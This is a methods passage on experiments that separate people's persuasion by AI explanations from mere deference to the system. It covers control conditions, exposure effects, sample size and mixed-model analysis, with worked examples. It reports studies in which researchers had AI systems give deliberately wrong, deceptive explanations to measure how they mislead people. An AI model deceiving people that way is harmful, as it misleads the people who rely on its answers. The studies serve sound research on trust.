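Drug researchers reduce carryover with a washout period, a gap between treatments. Penn State's *15.2*, a page from an online statistics course, gives five or more half-lives as a typical length. After five half-lives, about 3% of the drug (1/32) remains. If the exposure effect faded at the same rate, a 12-point effect would shrink to about 0.4 points over that period.

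Nobody knows how long an explanation's influence lasts, and some of it may never fade. Penn State gives the example of educational tests, where what people learn in the first period may affect them permanently. Waiting between periods could help with other kinds of carryover, such as tiredness or annoyance at a recent mistake.

Long breaks also have drawbacks. Some people won't come back, and those who do may have read a chatbot's explanations of other things during the week.

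Researchers can measure how quickly the effect of earlier explanations fades if they randomise the length of the break, but not if everyone has the same break. After reading twenty explanations, some people could immediately judge recommendations shown without explanations, and others could do so a week later. At both times, the researchers would compare them with people who had judged the same twenty items without explanations.

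### Explanations seen before the first item

Practice items can expose participants to explanations before the study begins. In *Responsibility* (2022), a comparison of ways to explain image classifiers, a tutorial showed each participant two example images with explanations from both of the methods they would judge. That was reasonable because every participant would see both methods anyway. In a factorial study of exposure, the same tutorial would leave no group without prior exposure. If the first two explanations produce most of the exposure effect, the study would miss most of it.

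It is safer for everyone to practise on recommendations without explanations, with a short on-screen note to introduce the explanation when it first appears. If only the people who will see explanations were given the tutorial, the groups would differ in their training as well as in whether they saw explanations.

Crowdworkers who take part in many studies cause a similar problem. *For Better or Worse* (2023) recruited 161 people through the online platform Prolific to play a game with or without explanations, and excluded anyone who had taken part in earlier studies with the same game. Researchers can easily exclude their own past participants but can't usually identify people who have seen similar explanations in another lab's study.

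Random assignment spreads these people evenly across the groups, so they don't make one group look better than another. They can still make an exposure effect look smaller than it is for everyone else. Suppose that 30% of the participants have already seen so many explanations that twenty more make no difference to them. If the effect on the other 70% is 12 points, the measured effect would be 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 points.

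It therefore helps to ask people what they have seen before, preferably in concrete terms. Truss and colleagues asked how often participants used AI and how often they used tools for explaining AI. Over 59% said they used explanation tools at least weekly, which seems high for fairly specialised software, so some may have been thinking of ordinary chatbots. A question such as "Have you taken part in a study where an AI explained its answers?" would be harder to misunderstand.

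The two questions gave conflicting results. The text raised trust more among people who used explanation tools less often, but also among people who used AI more often. Neither result measures the effect of exposure, because people chose how often to use these tools.

The software can record how many explanations a person had already seen during the study before each judgement, which claims they were about and whether the model had been right, so researchers don't have to rely on memory for this. Anyone reanalysing the data could then compare people on their first item, before any explanation in the study could have affected them.

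## Control conditions that separate reasons from trust in the source

A randomised study can show that an explanation raised agreement by 10 points without showing whether people were convinced by its reasons or just deferred more to the system. Researchers can separate these causes by changing only one part of what people see.

### Bare recommendations

Comparing people who see only "The model's answer: false" with people who also see the explanation about tall buildings measures the explanation's persuasion effect. Comparing the answer-only group with people who judge the claim without AI shows how many adopt the answer without being given reasons for it.

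In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated how true 20 news headlines were on a scale from 1 to 5, saw an AI system's verdict on each and then revised their rating. Some people saw only a bare recommendation ("This is true" or "This is false"), while others also saw an explanation from the language model GPT-3. Many of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. The table shows how far the wrong verdicts moved people's ratings.

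| | False headlines called true | True headlines called false |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of the explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanations made wrong verdicts more convincing, but they contributed only about 30% of the total effect in each column, and the rest came from the verdict alone.

Wrong verdicts without explanations had a larger effect on people who reported more trust in AI. The additional effect of an explanation did not detectably vary with trust. We would expect this if people accept a bare verdict out of deference and an explanation persuades them in some other way. But people answered the trust questions after the task, so some may have reported more trust because the system had just convinced them.

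A bare recommendation can be a misleading control because, besides lacking reasons, it is shorter than an explanation and may look unfinished. A conversation differs from it in even more ways. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, conversations persuaded 42% of students and bare recommendations persuaded 17%, but the conversations also included flattery and replies to students' doubts, so the reasons may not explain the whole gap.

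### Empty explanations

The effect of an explanation's appearance is agreement when people see an empty explanation minus agreement when they see only a recommendation. The effect of the reasons is agreement when people see a real explanation minus agreement when they see an empty one.

Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The Drawback of Insight*, compared three conditions. They showed 225 people 60 blurred photographs of objects, with labels that supposedly came from an AI, and asked how much they agreed with each label on a seven-point scale. One group saw "This is a trophy." Another saw "This is a trophy because it looks like a trophy." A third group read that it was a trophy because it had a gold-coloured cup and a white square base.

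Explanations lowered agreement among people who were uncomfortable with technology and among people high in neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or sad. People low in neuroticism agreed about equally in all three groups. Pias and colleagues suggest that extra information overwhelms some people or makes the system seem more complicated.

Detail probably didn't cause the drop in agreement, despite the paper's subtitle, *Detailed Explanations Can Reduce Agreement with XAI*. Compared with having no explanation, each additional point of neuroticism went with a drop in agreement of 0.13 points for meaningful explanations and 0.15 for empty ones. An empty explanation such as "because it looks like a trophy" seems to have too little detail to overwhelm anyone. Perhaps people check any reason they are given against the photograph, and a blurred photograph doesn't look much like a trophy. Lower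 agreement could even have been an improvement, since a fifth of the labels were wrong and the analysis didn't separate them from the correct ones.

Earlier results with empty explanations also vary. Shymanski and colleagues describe several, and their own participants were about equally satisfied with an agent whether its explanations were useful or empty. In one earlier experiment, with a system that recommended healthy choices, empty explanations changed people's trust as much as real ones did. In another, empty explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had written them.

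The main risk is that people notice the text is circular. If that annoys them, they may agree less often than they would with a bare recommendation, and the real reasons will look more effective than they are. Researchers can instead use a real explanation taken from another item. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quality Without Usefulness* with forecasts of a household's electricity use, and concluded that the mere presence of text had raised confidence. Their judges were language models, so the experiment illustrates the method but can't show how people would react. With people, the explanation should come from a similar item, because they would notice one that was about an unrelated topic.

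### Arguments for opposite answers

Another control gives one group an argument for an answer and another group an argument against it. Both groups start with the same knowledge, so if the group that read the argument for the answer rates it higher, the text is changing people's judgement.

In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues collected 3,000 human ratings of answers to common-sense questions. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and one answer was "bedroom". The language model GPT-4o wrote one argument that this was plausible, because bedrooms are private and quiet, and another that it was implausible, because many people share theirs. People read one argument or both and rated the answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

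On questions about social situations, arguments against an answer lowered its average rating in 69% of cases, while arguments for an answer raised it in only 28%. On more general questions, the figures were 33% and 30%. The 33% may be a mistake, because ratings on those questions fell by 0.76 points on average after an argument against. If only a third of them fell, those would have had to fall by more than 2 points on average.

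The average ratings give a clearer picture. Those without arguments are worked out from the reported changes.

| Questions and answers | No argument | For | Against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, correct answer | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social, wrong answer | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| General, correct answer | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| General, wrong answer | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

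Arguing for an answer made it seem more plausible if it was wrong but less plausible if it was correct. Palta and colleagues suggest that this drop occurs because people expect a speaker to say no more than necessary. If someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers may conclude that it is at most plausible.

The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two sets of raters could explain part of this. Comparing the ratings given with arguments for and those given with arguments against is safer, since Palta and colleagues collected both sets themselves. These ratings differed by 0.6 to 1.1 points in every row.

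Comparing opposite arguments doesn't rule out deference, because each argument also states a conclusion. A reader who sees that "the bedroom is an implausible choice" can lower her rating without considering the reasons. Researchers therefore need two more groups, each shown only one of the two verdicts. Suppose 65% of people call the lightning claim false after an argument that it is false, and 40% do after an argument that it is true. If the verdicts alone produce rates of 58% and 48%, the difference is 25 points with arguments and 10 without, so the arguments add 15 points.

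Researchers can also show both arguments to the same person. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), using science and mathematics problems that most participants couldn't solve. Each person judged eight of a model's answers, half of them wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Truth sensitivity |
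|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |

The figures Palod and colleagues report don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanations really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Truth sensitivity was higher with every kind of explanation than with none, and it was as high with the full reasoning as with the two-sided arguments. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw the two-sided arguments. But with 25 people in each group, a difference in truth sensitivity between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 19 points, so the study is too small to rank the explanations.

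### Valid and invalid reasoning for the same claim

If people judge an explanation by its reasons, they should agree less when the reasons don't support the answer. To test this, researchers keep the claim, verdict, length and tone the same and change only the reasoning. If the claim is that lightning never strikes the same place twice, one group might read that this is false because lightning tends to strike tall objects and a tower is still tall after the first strike. Another group might read that it is false because lightning is hotter than the surface of the Sun, which is true but irrelevant.

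Danry and colleagues called an explanation valid if the verdict would have to be true whenever the explanation was true. When the system called false headlines true, people believed them less after invalid explanations than after valid ones, by 0.35 points (*p* = .02). They conclude that people find logically invalid explanations less credible.

The result for true headlines complicates this. The system called these headlines false, so a less credible explanation should have left people's belief higher. Belief was instead an estimated 0.31 points lower, although the difference was not significant (*p* = .13). People may have given lower ratings after any invalid explanation, whether it argued that the headline was true or false.

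Each headline also had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations were about different headlines, some of which may have been harder to believe to begin with. A better test would use both a valid and an invalid explanation for every headline, with each person shown one of the two at random.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* came closer to separating reasons from trust in the source. Participants used a person's age and education to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000. A model gave them its own prediction and highlighted either age or education as more important. Seventy participants believed that education mattered more and that income rose with both. They agreed with 90.7% of predictions when the model highlighted education and 83.6% of the same predictions when it highlighted age (*p* = .017). The reason therefore affected agreement,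 but participants accepted most predictions even when they thought the reason was poor.

If valid and invalid explanations are equally persuasive, people may be deferring to the source, or they may have read carefully and missed the flaw. Asking them afterwards whether the reasons support the answer helps distinguish the two.

### Hidden and changed source labels

Researchers can measure the effect of the source by showing everyone the same text and randomly varying who they say wrote it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and named no author for the rest.

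The messages moved support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support moved 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human one, with a 95% interval from 2.89 less to 0.80 more. Disbelief in the labels doesn't explain why the difference was small, because 92% of the people who saw a label believed it. Excluding the other 8% increased the difference to 1.82 points (*p* = .063). But this removed 57 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

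The absence of a label effect doesn't show that people judged only the reasons, because they could have deferred equally to an AI expert and a human one. A study meant to detect deference should include a source that people have good reason to doubt.

The label mattered much more in *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 505 people rated the logic of 32 news comments from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a custom must be right because it is old. Humans had written all the comments with AI assistance, regardless of the label.

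| Label | Rated logic of comments with a fallacy | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Comments without fallacies got similar ratings under every label, averaging 3.84. The gap between these and the fallacious comments was therefore about 1.4 points without a label, but only 0.5 when people thought a human had written the comments. People who saw the two labels that put the human first also finished about three minutes sooner, so they may have read less critically.

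These two experiments may be compatible, because labels may matter mainly when the text is flawed. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in their messages, so a suspicious reader would have found little to object to. Consistent with this, the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made health messages less persuasive, but strong arguments partly offset this effect.

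Some labels also carry information that people should use. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. An invented photograph is poor evidence that something happened, so it is sensible to believe the claim less.

Leaving out the label doesn't always hide the source. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI, but they waited longer for a human partner because one had to be available. The researchers checked that the wait didn't account for the AI's advantage. Studies of live conversation should also check whether typing speed and writing style account for their results.

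### Items without familiar meaning

People can reject a model's answer because of what they already know, which hides how much they would otherwise defer to the model. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* kept participants from using this knowledge by renaming age and education "feature A" and "feature B", and agreement with the model rose from 54% to 71%.

Whether renaming the features raises agreement, and by how much, depends on which predictions people see. The researchers made half of the model's predictions contradict what most people believe about income. The 70 people who held those beliefs agreed with about 87% of the predictions that fitted their beliefs and 24% of those that didn't. If 90% of the predictions had fitted, these people would have agreed with about 0.9 × 87 + 0.1 × 24 = 81% of them, so renaming the features would probably have lowered agreement.

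This control also prevents people from judging the reasons, because they can't tell whether feature A should matter more than feature B. It measures how often people follow a model when they have little other information, which is probably more often than they would in a familiar task.

### Taking the model away

In a withdrawal test, people practise with the model and then judge new items without its help, so they have no answer to defer to. If people who practised with explanations do better than people who practised with answers alone, they learned something from the reasons.

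*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* gives an example of what people might learn from an explanation. A system for detecting fake hotel reviews highlighted the word "Chicago". The word was a useful clue, though not an obvious one, because people who invented reviews of Chicago hotels were less likely than real guests to mention details such as a particular street. A reader who works this out can look for the same clue without the system.

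The comparison group needs to see the model's answers too, as in Spitzer et al.'s study of buildings. A poor result doesn't show that people ignored the reasons, because someone could be rightly persuaded by the sentences about tall buildings and learn nothing that helps with a claim about vaccines.

### Whether people read the explanation

These controls reveal little about the effect of reasons if people don't read the reasons. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed 283 people's predictions of whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then chose again. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

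The researchers also hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer inside one explanation, and 87% of people missed it. That figure probably overstates how often people skip explanations, because the AI agreed with everyone's first choice on that item, and people generally spent about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed.

The explanations came as highlighted data, a bar chart or text, all with the same kind of information. When the AI's answer differed from a person's, the odds that the person would switch to the AI's answer were about 6.5 times as high with text as with no explanation (95% interval 2 to 22). Highlighting had no detectable effect. Format therefore seems to matter, perhaps because people spent longest on the text.

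Researchers should record the time spent on each item, because total time is too crude. Truss and colleagues found no significant relationship between total time and the size of their explanation effects. Even then, comparing quick and slow readers doesn't measure the effect of reading, because slow readers may have had harder cases. In the dropout study, people who took under two seconds over their final choice were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took over 20 seconds.

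It is better to control how long people have before they can answer. Marusich and colleagues showed explanations word by word, with pauses that averaged about 6 seconds per 100 words, and held back the answer buttons until the text was complete. But people who saw only the prediction could answer at once, so the two groups also differed in how long they had to think. Giving everyone the same delay would fix this, and a short question about the content would show whether people had used the time to read.

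### When deference is reasonable

The AI in the dropout study was right on 11 of 15 cases, or 73%. Participants were right 65.5% of the time on their own and 72.3% after seeing its suggestions. Someone who accepted every suggestion without reading anything else would have done slightly better than the average participant.

Judging by the reported switching rates, the AI was right in about 64% of disagreements, but people switched to its answer in only 43%. On average, they would have gained from switching more often. If a person is right 60% of the time on two-option questions, a model is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the model will be right in 86% of their disagreements, so the person can benefit from following it without understanding its reasons.

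People can also learn to defer for good reasons. Jones and colleagues propose that an adviser's answer can work as a cue, which people follow once they learn that it is usually right. On this account, it is sensible to follow a recommendation without an explanation when the adviser has a perfect record, but this is much harder to defend when the adviser has just been wrong four times.

Whether deferring to the source is a mistake also depends on the question. Nahar and colleagues asked about the logic of a comment that people could read for themselves, so the author's identity should have made no difference. When readers have to judge whether a medical claim is true and can't check it, the author's expertise is good evidence.

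No control can completely separate reasons from trust in the source when the reasons are factual claims that people accept because the source makes them. Even a careful reader has to believe that lightning often strikes the same tall building to find that explanation convincing, and she probably has no records of lightning strikes to consult. Someone who checks only the logic can still be persuaded by a valid argument with false premises.

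High average accuracy isn't always enough to justify deference. If a hospital asks a doctor to check a model's diagnoses and she always accepts them, she may be right more often than if she relied on her own judgement, but she will catch none of the model's errors. Researchers should therefore test whether people defer more to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, and whether they stop deferring when they have good evidence of a mistake.

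### Choosing a control

A study with only four groups should probably give one group no AI help, one a bare recommendation, one an empty explanation and one a real explanation. The other controls help explain any differences between these groups.

| Question | What to compare | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Do people adopt the answer without reasons? | A bare recommendation and no AI | The answer may remind people of something they know |
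| What does the explanation add? | A real explanation and a bare recommendation | Longer text may make the system look competent |
| Do the reasons matter, or only the look of an explanation? | Real and empty explanations | Obviously empty text may annoy people |
| Can arguments move people in either direction? | Arguments for and against an answer, and the same verdicts without arguments | One side may have no good arguments |
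| Do people notice bad reasoning? | Valid and invalid reasoning for the same answer | People may read carefully and still miss the flaw |
| Does the source matter? | The same text under different labels | People may trust both sources equally |
| How often do people follow the model when they can't use what they know? | The same items with real and meaningless names | The result depends on how often the model contradicts people's beliefs |
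| Did people learn something they can use? | New items without the model, after practice with explanations or bare answers | Good reasons for one item may not help with another |
| Did people read the explanation? | Time on each item, with a question about the content | People may take longer because the item is hard |
| Is people's deference reasonable? | Reliable and unreliable sources | People may have no way to tell which is which |

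## Sample size, analysis and reporting

Suppose a company wants to know why people accept the verdicts of its AI fact-checker. Its researchers randomly assign people to see the AI's recommendations with or without explanations on twenty claims, then randomly assign everyone again for ten test claims. The model is right on half of the claims.

Participants answer "Is this claim true or false?" for each test claim, and the researchers record whether the answer matches the model's. Participants then rate their agreement with the model on a seven-point scale. The two randomisations produce the four groups in the table of agreement rates. A fifth group first sees recommendations without explanations, then gets empty explanations in the test.

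### How many people to recruit

*Power* is the chance that a study will find a significant result if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. For that, the true effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error, which is the typical size of the error that chance puts into an estimate. If each person makes one judgement, the requirement is:

- people per group = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

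Here *p* and *q* are the two agreement rates, and 7.85 comes from squaring 2.8 before rounding it. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% takes 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people per group.

Asking each person about ten claims reduces the number of participants needed, but by less than a factor of ten, because someone who accepts one verdict is more likely to accept the next. The *design effect* measures how much this correlation reduces the information in the answers.

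- design effect = 1 + (items per person − 1) × correlation between one person's judgements

With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the study needs 385 × 1.9 ÷ 10, or about 73 people per group. Each added item reduces that number by less, and even with unlimited items the study would need about 39 people per group.

The correlation can be much higher than 0.1. In the crossover study by Truss and colleagues, Cronbach's alpha for understanding across the seven charts was .806, which implies an average correlation of about .37. Each score averaged two ratings, so the correlation between single ratings was probably lower. With a correlation of .37 and ten items per person, a study would still need about 167 people per group.

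The formula also doesn't account for exposure during the test. Raters who get explanations in the test are fresh only for the first item. If the exposure effect grew steadily to 12 points over twenty explanations, it would add an average of 2.7 points to their agreement over ten test items. The company's researchers therefore want to be able to estimate the persuasion effect from the first test item alone, which again requires 385 people per group.

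### Why interactions need more people

An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its estimate has sampling error from four groups instead of two. Suppose explanations raise agreement from 50% to 60% among fresh raters but leave experienced raters at 62%. The interaction is −10 points, and with one judgement per person, detecting it takes 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24 + 0.236 + 0.236) ÷ 0.01, or about 755 people per cell. If agreement instead rose from 50% to 60% among fresh raters and from 55% to 75% among experienced raters, the interaction would also be 10 points in size and would require about 726 people per cell.

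That is roughly twice the 385 needed for the simple comparison. The statistics blog Data Colada shows that testing whether something removes an effect always takes at least twice as many people per cell as detecting the effect. If the effect only shrinks, the study needs far more. For example, if experienced raters go from 62% to 66%, the interaction is −6 points and the study needs about 2,070 people per cell, or 394 with ten items each.

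*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) considers an interaction half as large as the average effect. The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect, so the study needs 4² = 16 times as many people in total to have the same power. A study with 80% power for the average effect has only 10% power for this interaction. If the interaction is significant, the estimate will on average be more than three times the true size.

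### How many claims to use

A study also samples claims, and ten claims may happen to have unusually good explanations. Suppose the effect of an explanation varies between claims with a standard deviation of 15 points. If everyone judges the same ten claims, the choice of claims alone gives a standard error of 15 ÷ √10 = 4.7 points. Detecting a 10-point effect with 80% power requires a standard error of 3.6 points or less, so no number of people would be enough. Drawing each person's ten claims from a pool of 100 reduces that part of the standard error to 1.5 points.

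Researchers in other fields often overlook this. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that few brain-imaging researchers would compare five very different people with five others, but many do the equivalent with pictures or words. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) note in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* that most power formulas don't cover studies that sample both people and materials. They recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people each responding to 40 words, but this figure is for reaction times and may not suit yes-or-no judgements.

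The company's researchers choose a sample of 400 people in each of the five groups, or 2,000 in total, and a pool of 100 claims. This design has close to 80% power to detect a 10-point persuasion effect on the first test item. Over all ten items, it also has about 80% power to detect a 6-point interaction, provided the interaction varies little between claims.

Researchers could check a planned sample size by simulation, generating thousands of artificial datasets with a known effect and counting how often the planned analysis detects it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) did this for a study of when people switch to an AI's answer. It fitted a model to a pilot with 57 people, used the model to simulate larger studies, and found that 300 people would give over 80% power, including for interactions. But a pilot of 57 people can easily overestimate an effect, and the full study will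 then be too small. Simulating the smallest effect that would matter in practice is safer.

Choosing a sample size from conventional defaults is worse. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) based its sample size of 28 people on a power calculation that used a "medium" effect and standard settings. A study of that size could easily miss a small effect on performance.

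### The regression model

A mixed logistic model can estimate all of these effects together. It predicts the log-odds that a person's answer matches the AI model's.

- log-odds of agreement = β₀ + β₁*E* + β₂*H* + β₃*EH* + β₄*C* + β₅*EC* + person + item

*E* and *H* stand for current and earlier explanations, coded 1 or 0 as in the four-cell table. *C* is +½ if the model is right on this item and −½ if it is wrong. The person term accounts for some people agreeing more readily than others, and the item term accounts for some of the model's answers being easier to accept.

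| Coefficient | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| β₁ | How much does an explanation raise agreement among fresh raters? |
| β₂ | How much do earlier explanations raise agreement with bare recommendations? |
| β₃ | Does an explanation affect experienced raters differently? |
| β₄ | Without explanations, how much more do people agree when the model is right? |
| β₅ | Do explanations change how well people tell right answers from wrong ones? |

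The researchers should add a term for the fifth group and terms for an item's position in the test, so they can estimate agreement on the first item. An *HC* term would show whether earlier explanations also changed truth sensitivity.

The meaning of each coefficient depends on how the researchers code the other variables. If *C* were 0 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones, β₁ would be the effect of explanations on only the items the model got wrong. A commenter on Gelman's post describes a hospital study in which the coefficient for leadership was about +1 and its interaction with hospital size about −1. The researchers concluded that leadership mattered in general, and more in small hospitals, but their estimates implied no effect in large ones.

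Log-odds are hard to interpret, so the researchers should convert the results into predicted agreement rates and report the differences in percentage points. They should do this for the interaction in particular, since its size depends on whether it is measured in log-odds or percentage points.

### Random slopes

The person and item terms in the statistical model are *random intercepts*. Each one raises or lowers agreement for that person or item by the same amount in every condition. A *random slope* lets the size of an effect vary between people or items. For example, an explanation might persuade nearly everyone about lightning and nobody about vaccines, and some people are better than others at spotting the AI's mistakes.

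If the model leaves out a slope that varies between people or claims, it treats repeated judgements by the same person, or of the same claim, as more independent than they are. This makes the standard errors too small, so chance differences look significant too often.

Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated experiments with no true interaction, in which one factor varied between people and the other within each person. The test should have given a false positive 5% of the time. When the model left out the random slope for the within-person factor, the false positive rate was 17% with four observations per person in each condition, 27% with eight and 40% with sixteen. Including the slope kept the rate at about 6%.

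Barr's rule is to find the factors in an interaction that vary within the same person or item and include a slope for their combination. In the company's study, each person judges both right and wrong answers, so testing β₅ requires a person slope for *C*. Each claim appears in every group, so testing β₃ requires an item slope for *EH*. The model has no person slope for *E*, because each person sees explanations on all of the test items or none.

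Adding a random slope for participants can greatly increase the standard error, even when the conclusion stays the same. When Truss and colleagues allowed the effect of their text to vary between people, the standard error for understanding rose from 0.041 to 0.066. The text still had a clear average effect, but about a quarter of participants rated their understanding lower with it than without it.

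*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* used only random intercepts. Its main test of whether early errors affected agreement had 12,862 degrees of freedom (roughly the number of independent pieces of information), although only 359 people took part. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) treats more degrees of freedom than participants as a sign that this kind of analysis is wrong. The order effect on hard images may be real, but it is probably less certain than its *p*-value (below .001) suggests.

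Researchers disagree about how many random slopes to include. Barr and colleagues recommend every slope the design allows. *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015) shows that this can greatly reduce power, and suggests keeping only the slopes that the data support. In their own simulations, Barr and colleagues found that using the data to choose slopes added little power.

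It seems best to keep the random slopes that a planned test depends on and to decide beforehand what to drop if the software can't fit the model. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of how infants learn rules, first removed the random effects that mattered least to its theory.

### Comparing ratings with performance

The company also wants to know whether explanations raise agreement ratings more than they raise accuracy. Ratings are measured in scale points and accuracy in percentage points, so the researchers divide each effect by that measure's standard deviation among people who saw no explanations. For example, if explanations raise the average rating by 0.4 points and the standard deviation is 1.6, the standardised effect is 0.25. If they raise accuracy by 2.4 percentage points and the standard deviation is 20, the standardised effect is 0.12.

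With 400 people per group, each effect has a standard error of about 0.07, so the rating effect is significant (*p* < .001) and the accuracy effect isn't (*p* = .09). The difference between the two effects is 0.13. If the two estimates correlate at .3, this difference has a standard error of 0.084 and is not significant (*p* = .12), so the results don't establish that explanations affect ratings more than accuracy. Data Colada calls it "bad reasoning" to infer a difference because one effect is significant and the other isn't.

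The researchers can estimate the uncertainty directly by resampling participants:

1. Draw 400 people at random from each group, with replacement, and keep each person's ratings and answers together.
2. Calculate both standardised effects and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

Resampling each participant's data together preserves the correlation between the measures. To draw conclusions about new claims, researchers need to resample the claims as well. They should also report how reliable each measure is, because random error makes standardised effects smaller. A short accuracy test may show a smaller standardised effect than a rating only because it is noisier.

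Whether two effects differ significantly can depend on the correlation between their estimates. In the first block of the experiment by Truss and colleagues, the text raised understanding by 0.349 points (*p* = .004) and trust by 0.095 (*p* = .40). The difference between these effects would not be significant if the estimates were uncorrelated (*p* ≈ .12), but it would be if they correlated at .5 (*p* ≈ .03).

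### Showing that an effect is small

The company's researchers need an equivalence test to show that an effect is negligible. They choose a margin of 5 points in either direction before seeing the data. They then run two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, to check whether the effect is above −5 and whether it is below +5. Both tests pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between −5 and +5.

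If the estimated exposure effect is 1 point with a standard error of 2, the 90% interval runs from −2.3 to 4.3 and the result passes the equivalence test. With a standard error of 3, the interval runs from −3.9 to 5.9, and the researchers could not claim either that there is an effect or that there is none.

Showing that an effect is small can take more people than detecting a large one. If the true effect is zero and agreement is around 50%, a study needs about 1,710 people per group making one judgement each, or 325 making ten each, for an 80% chance of showing that the effect is within the 5-point margin. The company's 400 participants should be enough for the exposure effect if that effect varies little between claims, which is plausible because the earlier explanations were about other claims.

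Truss and colleagues found no significant difference between explanations of single predictions and explanations of a whole model (*p* = .80 for understanding). They note that this doesn't establish that the two work equally well, because their test was not an equivalence test.

### Three possible results

The table shows three sets of invented results for the first test item. Each cell gives agreement when the model is right, followed by agreement when it is wrong.

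| Group | Persuasive reasons | Deference | Exposure bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, bare recommendation | 60% / 40% | 60% / 40% | 60% / 40% |
| Fresh, empty explanation | 61% / 41% | 69% / 49% | 61% / 41% |
| Fresh, real explanation | 78% / 42% | 70% / 50% | 62% / 42% |
| Experienced, bare recommendation | 61% / 41% | 61% / 41% | 72% / 52% |
| Experienced, real explanation | 79% / 43% | 71% / 51% | 74% / 54% |

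If reasons persuade people, explanations would raise agreement by 18 points when the model is right and by only 2 when it is wrong. Empty explanations would have almost no effect. Fresh raters' accuracy would rise from 60% to 68%, so the company could say that its explanations help people as well as persuade them.

In the deference case, explanations raise agreement by 10 points whether the model is right or wrong, and accuracy stays at 60%. Empty explanations have almost the same effect, so people are probably treating the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. If empty explanations had not raised agreement, the better conclusion would be that the reasons in the explanations persuade people of right and wrong answers alike.

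Overall agreement in the four main groups is 50%, 60%, 51% and 61% in both cases, so reporting only overall agreement would not distinguish persuasive reasons from deference.

In the exposure bias case, a current explanation raises agreement with wrong answers by 2 points and earlier explanations raise it by 12, so a careless comparison of the experienced panel with newcomers would show a 14-point increase. Practice cannot explain the 12 points because everyone has had the same practice, and neither can useful knowledge about the subject, which would have lowered agreement with wrong answers.

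### A checklist for published studies

To judge a study, readers need to know exactly which AI system participants saw. GUIDE-LLM, a 2026 checklist for behavioural research with language models, covers studies in which participants interact with a model. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reproduces its instructions, and *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) includes a completed version, with entries for the exact model, its settings, the prompts and whether the model kept conversation history. The latter paper also warns that the model behind a given name may change over time.

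A reader can check the rest with these questions:

- Had people with and without explanations seen the same number of explanations before the current item? If not, the comparison mixes the persuasion and exposure effects.
- Did random assignment last until the end? In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), exclusions were so uneven, with 38 people in one group and 9 in another, that the researchers assigned the last 151 participants to whichever groups were short. Those participants may differ from the earlier ones.
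- Does the sample size suit the main claim? A study with enough people to detect an average effect may have little chance of detecting an interaction.
- How many claims did people judge, and did the order vary? If everyone sees the same order, an effect of position can't be separated from an effect of the particular claims.
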